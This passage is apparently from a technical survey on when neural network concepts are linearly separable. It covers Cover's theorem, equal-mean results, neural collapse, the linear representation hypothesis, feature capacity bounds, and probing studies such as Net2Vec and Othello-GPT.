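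Cover calculated how often a new point is ambiguous, meaning that some separating hyperplanes put it on the positive side and others put it on the negative side. With 60 images in 2,048 dimensions, every new image in general position is ambiguous. If the labels are random, even ten times as many examples as dimensions would leave about one new point in nine ambiguous. So separability alone can't explain why a probe does well on held-out images. The examples must have some structure, and the training procedure must favour hyperplanes that fit it.

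37steps' *curse of dimensionality* makes a common objection to Cover's theory, that it treats all labellings as equally probable when real ones are not. This is fair for large datasets. If 20,000 images are separable in 2,048 dimensions, we can conclude only that the labels aren't random, and a labelling by average brightness might pass the same test. The objection doesn't affect the 60-image example, because a hyperplane can reproduce every labelling of those images, probable or not.

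The assumption of general position matters more. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out that if the points all lie in a flat subspace, the count still holds, but with the dimension of that subspace in place of the dimension of the full space. Hyperplanes could reproduce only 120 labellings of the 60 activation vectors if the vectors lay on one line, and about 1% of all possible labellings if they lay in a flat subspace of 20 dimensions.

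*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theorem to curved sets. Häberle and Bölcskei argue that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. Their result depends on how many directions each piece of the data spans, which can be more than the piece's own dimension. For example, a curve is one-dimensional, but if every stretch of it spans ten dimensions, hyperplanes through the origin can reproduce most labellings of up to about 20 points on it.

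Real activation vectors may lie close to such a subspace without lying exactly in it. They can then still be in general position, and a hyperplane can fit any labels by using the small deviations from the subspace, though it would probably classify new images poorly.

### Overlapping hulls

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Two finite sets are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls share no points.

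If a hyperplane separates the sets, their hulls can't meet. The score w·h + b of a weighted average of points is the weighted average of their scores, so it is positive everywhere in one hull and negative everywhere in the other. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, the hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects a shortest line segment between them separates the sets.

A single point shared by the two convex hulls therefore proves that no separating hyperplane exists. In the XOR pattern, the centre (½, ½) is the average of the two positives and also of the two negatives. If the hulls of two finite sets in d dimensions meet, some d + 2 or fewer of the points are enough to show it. In a layer of 2,048 dimensions, 2,050 well-chosen examples are always enough.

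The criterion also suggests that XOR requires more special conditions in high dimensions than in two. Two line segments in three or more dimensions usually miss each other, unlike the diagonals of a square. Suppose a layer maps four species to four clusters. If the centres don't lie in one plane and the clusters are tight enough, a hyperplane can separate any grouping of the species. Crabbé and van der Schaar's arrangement, with zebras and tigers in opposite corners, is therefore possible, but it requires either a particular alignment of the centres or clusters wide enough for the hulls to meet.

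### Equal means

If the positives and negatives have the same mean, no hyperplane separates them. The proof takes two lines:

1. If a hyperplane separates the sets, averaging the scores on each side gives w·m₊ + b > 0 for the mean of the positives and w·m₋ + b < 0 for the mean of the negatives.
2. If m₊ = m₋, these are the same number, which can't be both above and below zero.

Two classes can have different means and still not be linearly separable. For example, on a single axis, a positive example at 0 and negative examples at −1 and 3 have class means of 0 and 1, but the positive example lies between the two negatives, so no threshold separates the classes.

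Belrose and colleagues proved a related theorem in *LEACE* (2023). If the classes have the same mean and the loss is convex, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores the activations. Expected loss is the average penalty for a probe's errors, and a loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training linear probes.

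If all classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant predictor. Replacing each activation vector with its class mean replaces a linear predictor's outputs within each class with their average, which can't increase a convex loss. Since the class means are equal, the predictor now gives the same output for every point, so its original loss was at least as high as that of some constant predictor. *LEACE* also proves the converse for cross-entropy, that the class means must be equal if no linear predictor beats the best constant one.

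None of this applies to accuracy, which doesn't correspond to a convex loss. Suppose a layer outputs one number. Nine positives are at 1 and one is at −9, while nine negatives are at −1 and one is at 9, so both classes have a mean of 0. A threshold at 0 classifies 18 of the 20 points correctly, and the number has an AUC of 0.81. But a probe that minimises cross-entropy gives the number a weight of zero, because at that weight the gradients from the two distant points cancel those from the other 18. The probe outputs the same probability for every point, so its accuracy is 50% and its AUC is 0.5.

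*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for the AUC. Equal means make a fully trained cross-entropy probe constant on its training data, but some linear scores can still be informative. A method that directly minimises the number of errors, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) aims to do, would find the threshold at 0. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) gives a separate definition, based on accuracy, of when linear predictors cannot recover a concept.

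Classes with equal overall means can also differ within subgroups. In the XOR pattern, both class means are (½, ½), but the second coordinate separates the classes perfectly among the points with h₁ = 0, and again, with the sign reversed, among the points with h₁ = 1.

He and colleagues prove a more general result for two correlated yes-or-no properties, such as "indoors" and "contains a person". If the layer's means differ between indoor and outdoor images, the means for images with and without people can't be equal both overall and within each of those two groups. If they were equal within each group, the overall means would still differ, because the share of indoor scenes is different in images with people than in images without. Whether two means are equal therefore depends on the mix of examples as well as on the network.

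### Four shapes

The table below compares four arrangements of points in a plane. Each has equal numbers of positives and negatives, which are spread evenly over their regions in the first three. The last three columns give the accuracy of the best possible hyperplane, a linear probe that minimises cross-entropy, and a quadratic classifier.

| Shape | Positives | Negatives | Best hyperplane | Cross-entropy probe | Quadratic |
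|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | h₁ from 0 to 2 | h₁ from −2 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Band | h₁ from −1 to 1 | h₁ from −2 to −1 or from 1 to 2 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| Ball in a shell | less than 1 from the origin | 2 to 3 from the origin | 68% | 50% | 100% |
| XOR | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 75% | 50% | 100% |

In each of the last three rows, the two classes have the same mean, so the cross-entropy probe learns nothing. The best hyperplane still does better than guessing. For the band, the rule "h₁ is below 1" gets all the positives and half the negatives right, and for XOR a line can get three of the four corners right. For the ball, the best accuracy falls as the number of dimensions grows, reaching about 62% at 2,048 dimensions.

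The band and the XOR pattern are symmetric about their centres, so every linear score has an AUC of 0.5 on them, as it does on the ball in a shell. An accuracy of 75% could mean that a layer encodes a concept imperfectly in a half-space or perfectly in a band. Reporting the AUC as well would help distinguish the two cases, because we should expect it to be well above 0.5 only in the first. Real data are rarely this symmetric, so the difference would usually be less clear.

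### Adding a coordinate

A quadratic classifier is a linear classifier that also takes the squares and products of the original coordinates as inputs. One extra coordinate is enough to separate each of the three shapes that a hyperplane in the original space cannot.

- For the band, add h₁². It is below 1 for the positives and above 1 for the negatives, so a threshold at 1 separates them.
- For the ball in a shell, add the squared distance from the origin, h₁² + h₂². It is below 1 for the positives and at least 4 for the negatives.
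- For XOR, add the product h₁h₂. *Linear Separability* gives the score h₁ + h₂ − 2h₁h₂ − 0.5, which is 0.5 for both positives and −0.5 for both negatives.

The added coordinate also gives the classes different means. In the XOR pattern, h₁h₂ averages 0 for the positives and ½ for the negatives. The four corners are now in general position in three dimensions, so a plane can reproduce all 16 labellings instead of the 14 a line could in two dimensions.

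Cover extended the counting theorem to spheres and quadratic surfaces. The same formula applies, with the number of adjustable coefficients in place of d + 1, as long as the points are in general position for the new surfaces. A sphere needs only one more coefficient than a hyperplane, for the squared distance. A full quadratic classifier on 2,048 activations has 2,100,225 coefficients, so it can fit any labels on two million images. Held-out accuracy therefore matters even more when comparing it with a linear probe.

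A network's layers can transform the data in a similar way, as the two ReLU units did for the magnitude code. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) uses Cover's theorem to count the labellings that become separable after a non-linear transformation. The transformation doesn't even have to add dimensions. Two ReLU units can make the XOR pattern separable while keeping it in a plane:

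| (h₁, h₂) | Concept present? | u = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) | v = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) | u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The new layer maps both positive corners to (1, 0), and the line u − 2v = ½ separates that point from the negative corners, which map to (0, 0) and (2, 1). A linear probe on this layer could classify all four corners correctly, compared with at most three on the earlier layer.

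Without the ReLU, the layer would output Ah + c for some matrix A and vector c. A linear score on that output, w·(Ah + c) + b, is still linear in h, so a hyperplane could separate the concept after the layer only if one already separated it before.

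## Theories of why training would make concepts linear

Most classifiers end in a linear step, which can only separate classes with flat boundaries. If such a network classifies its training images correctly, flat boundaries must therefore separate those images by class in its last hidden layer. Several theories try to extend this result from the labeled classes to concepts, which usually have no training labels.

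### What the softmax requires

The output layer of a classifier computes a total, wₖ·h + bₖ, for each class k. Softmax turns these totals into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the class with the largest total gets the highest probability. The totals for tiger and lion are equal where (w_tiger − w_lion)·h + (b_tiger − b_lion) = 0, which is the equation of a hyperplane. If the network classifies every training photograph correctly, this hyperplane separates all the tigers from all the lions.

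The softmax thus guarantees a hyperplane between any two classes, but a single hyperplane may not separate one class from all the others, such as "warm" from both "cold" and "hot".

The guarantee also doesn't extend to concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar showed this by placing tigers and zebras in opposite corners. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and maps tigers to (1, 1), zebras to (−1, −1), lions to (1, −1) and cows to (−1, 1). Let each class's weight vector be five times its corner, with no constants. A tiger then gets totals of 10 for tiger, 0 for lion and cow, and −10 for zebra, which gives tiger a probability of 0.9999. The other species do equally well, so training has almost nothing left to correct. But "striped" is an XOR pattern on this square, so no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

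Whether training would actually produce such a square depends on how many dimensions the layer has.

### Neural collapse

In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho found that image classifiers approach an arrangement called neural collapse if training continues until the error on the training set is close to zero. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the activation vectors of each class shrink to a single point, these class points become equally distant from their common average and from one another, and the weight vectors of the output layer line up with them. Points that are all equally far apart form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. *Position* (2025), a paper about simplified models of training, gives the example of ResNet18, an image classifier whose last layer converges to a simplex of ten points when it learns the ten classes of CIFAR10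 photographs.

In a simplex, a hyperplane can separate any group of classes from the rest. If the n class points are measured from their average and scaled to length 1, the dot product of any two different class vectors is −1/(n − 1). If w is the sum of the vectors for a group of s classes, every class in the group scores (n − s)/(n − 1), which is positive, and every other class scores −s/(n − 1), which is negative. Four of the CIFAR10 classes are vehicles and six are animals, so the vehicles would score about 0.67 and the animals about −0.44. The same method separates cats, ships and frogs from the other seven classes, with the same gap between the two scores.

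This makes the square less of a problem. Four equally spaced points need only three dimensions, and ResNet50's last hidden layer has 2,048, enough for the 1,000 classes it usually learns. But it also makes successful probes less informative. After neural collapse, a hyperplane would separate striped species from the rest simply because the network had learned to tell species apart, and it would separate a meaningless group of species equally well.

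A simplex of n classes needs at least n − 1 dimensions. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens with fewer. In two dimensions the class points form a regular polygon, so four species end up on a square. The theory treats all classes alike, so the corner opposite the tigers could hold zebras, lions or cows. If it holds zebras, "striped" is the XOR pattern.

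Radon's theorem guarantees that d + 2 or more classes in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, so that no linear boundary separates them. With exactly 2d classes, the analysis by Alcala and colleagues puts the class points in d pairs of opposites, with each pair at right angles to the others. A split is then inseparable whenever both groups contain a complete pair, because both hulls include the centre. In this arrangement, only about 11% of the possible splits of 20 classes in ten dimensions are separable. Single classes are easier to separate. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) shows that even when classes far outnumber dimensions, training can maximise the smallest margin between any one class and the rest.

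Neural collapse would also destroy some concepts. If some cows are spotted and others plain, complete collapse maps both kinds to the same point, so no probe, linear or not, could tell them apart. The theory is also idealised. It usually treats the activation vectors of the training examples as free variables, so it describes the best arrangement for the last hidden layer, not the earlier ones. *Linguistic Collapse* adds that a perfect simplex requires equally common classes and unambiguous labels. Language models meet neither condition, because their classes are tokens (words or parts of words). Some tokens are far more common than others, and most contexts allow several next tokens. Language models also have too many classes for a perfect simplex. LLaMA-2 7B, for example, has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions in its last hidden layer.

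### Separable concepts and parallel differences

When many researchers call a concept linear, they mean something stricter than separability, which is that the concept changes the activation vector in the same way whatever else the input contains. If stripes are linear in this sense, the step from lion to tiger should point in the same direction as the step from cow to zebra. The cosine of the angle between the two steps measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

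| Arrangement | Tiger | Zebra | Lion | Cow | "Striped" separable? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, zebra opposite tiger | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | no | −1 |
| Tetrahedron | (1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | yes | 0 |
| Square, cow opposite tiger | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | yes | 1 |

In the tetrahedron, the first coordinate separates the striped species from the others. But a probe trained only on tigers and lions would probably learn the direction between them, (1, 0, 1). Zebras and cows both score 0 along that direction, so the probe could not recognise stripes on a zebra. Neural collapse therefore gives separability without the parallel steps that would let a concept vector transfer from one kind of animal to another.

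Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out how this cosine changes during training. They solve the problem exactly for a network without non-linear units, trained on data with two yes-or-no concepts. For the four species, the concepts could be "striped" and "cat". The solution depends on a ratio ν, which compares the strength of the XOR grouping (tigers and cows against zebras and lions) with the strength of the concept itself. If the ratio is νₓ in the inputs and ν_y in the training targets, the cosine ends at

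(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

If the targets label "striped" and "cat" separately, then ν_y = 0 and the cosine ends at 1. If the targets are only species labels, then ν_y = 1 and the cosine depends on the inputs. It would be 1/3 with νₓ = 1/4, and 0 with νₓ = 1, as in the tetrahedron. On this theory, species labels can produce a partly parallel "striped" direction, but only if the structure of the images already favours it.

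Yang and colleagues also calculate how well a probe trained in one context works in another. If the two groups in the new context are four standard deviations apart, the probe's error there is about 2% when the cosine is 1, 25% when it is 1/3 and 50% when it is 0.

The cosine also depends on the starting weights. If νₓν_y is below 1 and training starts from very small weights, the cosine rises close to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. If training stops during this period, the concepts will be nearly parallel, but further training would make them less so. Small image networks trained on pictures of simple objects matched the theory's main predictions about depth and starting weights, although they violated most of its assumptions. In networks with ReLU units, the inputs matter more and the targets less, so separate labels for the two concepts bring the cosine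 to 1 only if νₓ is at most 1.

### Word pairs in language models

A language model also ends in a softmax. Its last layer outputs an activation vector h for the text so far, each token y has its own vector u_y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(h·u_y). The log-odds between two tokens are therefore linear in h:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king).

This gives the pair "king" and "queen" a direction, and the pair "man" and "woman" another, without further assumptions. Gender has a single direction only if the differences are parallel across pairs. Park, Choe and Veitch based a formal definition on this condition in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept.

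Lee and colleagues divide the resulting definition into three claims: all the pairs lie in a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector to h can change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates part of the last claim as two requirements. Adding the concept's vector must raise the probability that the next word has the attribute, and it must not change any concept that can vary independently. For example, a vector for gender shouldn't turn English into French.

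Park and colleagues prove that the three claims about how a concept can be linear agree under a suitable inner product, which is a rule for computing lengths and angles. Their theorem doesn't explain why training would make the pairs parallel. In LLaMA-2 7B, they found common directions for gender, translation, plurals and capital cities, among others, but not for parts and wholes.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, show that the training objective and gradient descent together promote linear concepts. They model text as generated by hidden concepts and analyse a softmax model that learns to predict the next token by minimising cross-entropy. Many sets of vectors can give equally good predictions, so the objective alone doesn't determine the geometry. But gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards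 some of these solutions. For a linear classifier on separable data, for example, it tends towards the hyperplane with the widest margin. They confirmed the result on data simulated from their model of text and checked some of its predictions on LLaMA-2.

Unlike the theorem of Park and colleagues, this is a real derivation, but it describes an ideal end point. Yang and colleagues note that it implies perfectly parallel differences once training has converged, whereas in practice their cosine similarity seldom reaches 1.

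Both theories also concern the next word rather than the text already read, so "gender" means the gender of the next word. Truthfulness has no obvious pair of single tokens, and Lee and colleagues give the Golden Gate Bridge as another feature that doesn't fit. Park and colleagues later extended their work to categories and their members, but *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* points out that this version still requires single tokens, so it cannot express that Babe Ruth is a baseball player.

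### Right angles among random concepts

Park and colleagues also reported that the vectors for independent concepts, such as gender and language, were nearly perpendicular. This looked like evidence that training gives each concept its own direction.

But a model's predictions don't determine the angles between its vectors. If we double the first coordinate of every h and halve the first coordinate of every token vector, every product h·u_y stays the same, so the predictions do too, but the angles change. Park and colleagues therefore had to choose an inner product. In practice, they rescaled the token vectors to have equal variance in every direction, which is called whitening.

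Whitening produces most of the right angles by itself. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. The sum of the vectors for "king" and "seven" is then perpendicular to the sum for "blue" and "run", and any invented categories would pass the test as long as they had no tokens in common. Real vocabularies have more tokens than a layer has dimensions, but random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and Lee and colleagues report that critics found the same for random concepts. Even joy and sadness were roughly perpendicular, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions.

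Park and colleagues then compared a category vector with a random one. The vector for "animal" was nearly perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal", but a random vector r was not perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and r. Lee and colleagues reply that this contrast is trivial. Since "mammal" and r are nearly perpendicular, the dot product (mammal − r)·r is close to −|r|², which is never zero.

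The critique removes a piece of evidence about how concepts relate to one another. It doesn't count against linear separability, which doesn't depend on angles and isn't changed by whitening.

### Recovering the variables behind the data

Other theorists ask when training must recover the variables that generated the data. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues. Suppose an unknown function g, however complicated, turns hidden variables z into images. If a network f with a linear classifier on top learns to classify the images with the lowest possible cross-entropy, then under the theorem's assumptions, the activation vector f(g(z)) is a linear function of z.

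This theorem is the most direct reply to Crabbé and van der Schaar. If one of the hidden variables measured how striped an animal is, a linear probe could read it from the last hidden layer, even though the labels named only species. But the theorem makes demanding assumptions. The hidden variables must lie on a sphere, with classes clustered around central points, and the layer must have as many dimensions as there are variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that real layers probably have far fewer dimensions than the world has variables, and that some variables, such as an object's orientation, have a shape that doesn't fit into a flat space. The theorem also can't hold in a layer after complete neural collapse, because such a layer retains only the class.

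In an illustration by Klindt and colleagues, adding a vision transformer's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball gave a vector close to the one for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the similarity was well above the baseline, while adding the pixels gave no such result. But a purely additive code would confuse some scenes, because the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" have the same sum whether the triangle is blue or red. A network that can tell these scenes apart must use more than the sum of its concepts.

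*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, if language models assign the same probabilities to the next token, a linear property holds in all of them or in none. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" might be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Linearity would then follow from the distribution a model has learned rather than from an accident of one training run. The theorem does not show which linear properties hold for a given distribution.

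Some results of this kind assume linearity rather than derive it. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, prove that data can determine a set of concepts up to simple linear changes, but they define concepts as flat subspaces. They chose that definition because experiments had already found linear concepts, so citing their theorem as a reason to expect such concepts would be circular.

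### How many features a layer can hold

A language model presumably needs more features than any of its layers has dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many dimensions d it takes to store m features if at most k are present in any input. They assume linear storage, which means that each feature i has a fixed vector aᵢ, and h is the sum of the vectors for the features present, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

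A linear probe bᵢ for feature i then picks up its own feature plus some interference, bᵢ·aⱼ, from every other feature j that is present. The interference from k features can add up, so each contribution must stay below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Random directions are close enough to perpendicular for this if d is about k² log m. Garg and colleagues prove that d must be at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) for any choice of directions, so none does much better than random. A non-linear method can search for the smallest combination of features that adds up to h, which needs only about k·log(m/k) dimensions.

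Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 900 dimensions for non-linear reading and 20,000 for linear reading when 100 of a million features are present at once. A layer could therefore store every feature as a direction and still have too few dimensions for linear probes to read them all. The lower bound for linear reading also applies to yes-or-no features that a probe only has to classify, so it limits linear separability too.

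The bound covers every possible combination of k features, including the worst case. In a typical combination, some of the interference is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels. If a probe is allowed to fail on a few inputs, it will probably work with fewer dimensions than the formula requires.

These results refine the readout argument. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and then applying an increasing function such as the ReLU doesn't help a unit read more features. A unit in the next layer therefore has the same limit as a linear probe. Features that the network uses only after several more layers could be packed more tightly.

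The results also give another reason not to expect feature vectors to be at right angles. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and "happy" adds (1, 1). The two vectors are 45 degrees apart, but the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read the two features without interference. Each probe has to be perpendicular to the other feature's vector, but the feature vectors can be close together. Garg and colleagues prove that nearly parallel feature vectors can work even for very large numbers of features, if the vectors can be longer than 1.

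### Final-layer proofs and middle-layer results

Lee and colleagues identify a mismatch between these theories and the experiments. The proofs of Park and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues start from the formula h·u_y, which describes only the last layer, but most experiments find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers. Probes for sentiment and steering, which means adding a concept's vector while the model runs, both work best there and get worse towards the last layer. Linear probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through the model. A study of six behaviours, including hallucination and sycophancy, got its best results at the 15th of 28 layers. The non-linear encodings in the survey come most often from the last layer, where the theories predict linear ones.

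The theory of Yang and colleagues does cover the layers in between, at least for linear networks, but it doesn't predict a peak in the middle. The inverse hyperbolic tangent of the cosine changes in equal steps from the input to the last layer, so the cosine can rise or fall with depth but can't do both. For example, if the cosine is 0 in the input and 0.9 after six layers, it is about 0.63 after three. The image model DINOv3 fits this prediction, since its cosine for shape increases through the layers, but the language models in the survey do not.

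Non-linear units could account for part of the difference. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with symmetric data, two common kinds of non-linear unit never bring the cosine closer to 1 and generally move it further away. They tested this on the language model Gemma 4 E2B by removing the non-linearity from the block just before the final activations. The cosine rose for all 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish. Linear probes also generalised better, but only by about one percentage point on average. This doesn't explain why the last layer would do worse than the middle ones, since the earlier layers contain the same kind of unit.

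A more promising explanation is that the last layers specialise in the next token. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews evidence that features of meaning emerge in the middle layers and that the final layers become too closely tuned to the training task. In multilingual models, for example, the similarity between languages increases until about three quarters of the way through the network and then declines. This fits the softmax theories' focus on the next word. The sentiment of a whole review may matter little for predicting "the". But much of the evidence comes from comparisons with brain activity. It also suggests why the middle layers are rich in meaning without explaining why they would encode that meaning linearly. Lee and colleagues make the same complaint about a 2025 analysis by Skean and colleagues and list the question as an open problem.

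Henighan and Olah suggested in 2023 that networks tend to encode features linearly because later layers can then retrieve them easily. This is close to the readout argument, and it fits the middle layers well because many later units may use the same feature. However, Lee and colleagues call it largely speculative, and it includes no measure of retrieval difficulty that would predict which features are worth encoding linearly.

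Normalization might also make concepts linear. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, mentions that language models repeatedly rescale their activation vectors to a standard length. Rescaling makes (3, 4) and (6, 8) identical, so a network can't safely store information in a vector's length and might use its direction instead. This would rule out a concept that depended only on distance from the origin, but not an XOR pattern or a band, because both can exist among vectors of equal length. Braun presents the idea only as a possibility, and also mentions normalization among the reasons features might share directions or lie on curved surfaces.

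The theory with the best empirical support is that linearity depends on how often facts appear in the training data. Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that a relation tends to be linear when the two things it connects, such as a country and its capital, often occur together in the training text. So far this is a correlation, as Lee and colleagues note. Frequency would also explain only why some relations are linear and others aren't, not why the middle layers show them best.

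## Experiments with linear classifiers

Researchers can't determine from theories of training which concepts a particular layer encodes linearly, so they train linear probes and measure how well the probes do. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of what can be read from a network's activations. The experiments take little compute, but their results are hard to interpret, since a probe can score well by memorising individual words or badly because the analyst labelled the wrong concept.

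### Separability at each depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained separate linear classifiers, called probes, at many points in an image network to predict the same classes as the network itself. In ResNet-50, the probes got 94% of validation photographs wrong after the first block of layers and 31% wrong after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only once from one block to the next, from 76% to 77%.

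Part of this improvement could come from the later probes having more inputs, which lets them fit more. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all image positions, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. But the error also fell where the number of channels stayed the same, for example from 77% to 51% across six blocks with 1,024 channels, so the classes did become easier to separate. Since no layer can add information about the class, the layers must have changed how that information is represented. The training loss acts directly only on the last layer, so Alain and Bengio regard separability in the earlier layers as a by-product.

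The steady rise may be specific to the classes a network learns to name. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) probed a smaller network, ResNet-18, for two concepts. Accuracy rose with depth for "snake", which they assembled from 17 of the network's own classes. The other concept was a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, such as pomegranate seeds against a flat background, and its accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. They had only 20 validation images for this second concept, so each image accounted for five percentage points. However, earlier researchers had found individual neurons for the same pattern in the middle layers of another network.

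### Single filters and combinations

A filter in an image network applies the same weights at every position in the picture. Early interpretability researchers often looked for one filter per concept, such as a "dog" filter. One filter plus a threshold is a linear classifier, but its hyperplane has to be perpendicular to one axis of the latent space. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) tested whether hyperplanes at other angles do better.

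They used more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials, textures and colours. For each concept and each convolutional layer of the image classifier AlexNet, they trained one linear classifier on all the filters and another on the single filter with the largest weight. On validation images, the classifier using all the filters did at least as well as the one using a single filter for 85 to 90% of concepts, depending on the layer. In the last convolutional layer, it did worse for 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training images, so it probably overfitted. For most kinds of concept in that layer, accuracy stopped improving once the classifier used around 50 filters.

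Fong and Vedaldi also trained classifiers that combined filters to mark which pixels belonged to a concept. These combinations matched or beat the best single filter for 76 to 92% of concepts. But before combining the filters, they converted each activation to a yes or no, depending on whether it was in the top 0.5% for its filter. The resulting boundary is not a hyperplane in the original latent space, so only their first test is relevant to linear separability.

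Net2Vec is good evidence that concepts seldom correspond to single filters. It doesn't show whether a curved boundary would have done even better, and Fong and Vedaldi name the restriction to linear combinations as a limitation of their method.

### Concept vectors from random images

The CAV of a random set of images can get an extreme TCAV score. Suppose the gradient of the zebra score points in roughly the same direction for every zebra photograph. Almost any vector will then have a positive sensitivity for nearly all the photographs or for almost none, so its TCAV score will be close to 1 or 0.

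If we swap two random sets, the vector reverses and a score of s becomes 1 − s, so the scores of random pairs average 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore use a t-test to compare the average score over many runs with 0.5, and halve the usual significance threshold to correct for multiple tests.

The test is easy to pass with 500 runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The test also guards against an unlucky choice of negatives but not of positives, because only the negatives change between runs. If all 30 pictures of stripes happen to have a blue background, every run uses those same pictures.

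### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

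Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the state of the board. For each square, they trained probes to predict whether it was black, white or empty from one activation vector. Linear probes did poorly and small neural networks did well, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then probed the same network with the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The table gives the range of accuracies across layers.

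| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 76.9–79.6% | 62.2–75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 88.7–98.3% | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 90.9–99.6% |

The figures in Lee and colleagues' survey, 62 to 75% and 99%, match the second paper, with some qualifications. The probes chose among three answers, including "empty". Only the earliest point that Nanda and colleagues probed gave 62%, and every later point gave 74 to 75%. The original measurements were a few points higher. The network has eight layers, not the seven reported in the survey.

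In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76%. The linear probes scored 75%, so they had learned very little about colour.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports this with a different method. It gave a linear classifier a record of which discs the players had placed, ignoring all later flips, and then added the network's activations. Adding the activations lowered accuracy for black and white by 0.1 percentage points but raised it for "mine" and "theirs" by 18 points.

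### Why the labels mattered

Black moves on odd-numbered turns, so, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains, a black disc belongs to the current player on odd turns and to the opponent on even ones. Suppose the network has one direction for ownership and another for whose turn it is:

| Ownership | Player to move | Product | Colour of disc |
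|---|---|---|---|
| mine (+1) | black (+1) | +1 | black |
| yours (−1) | black (+1) | −1 | white |
| mine (+1) | white (−1) | −1 | white |
| yours (−1) | white (−1) | +1 | black |

Colour is the product of ownership and turn parity (each coded as +1 or −1), which is the XOR pattern. If the four cases are equally common, every linear score along these two directions has an AUC of 0.5 for colour, even though ownership is perfectly separable. A small neural network can compute the product, which explains why the non-linear probes succeeded. Both papers measured the network correctly. A linear probe for "black" would also have worked if trained only on odd-numbered turns, because "black" and "mine" refer to the same squares on those turns.

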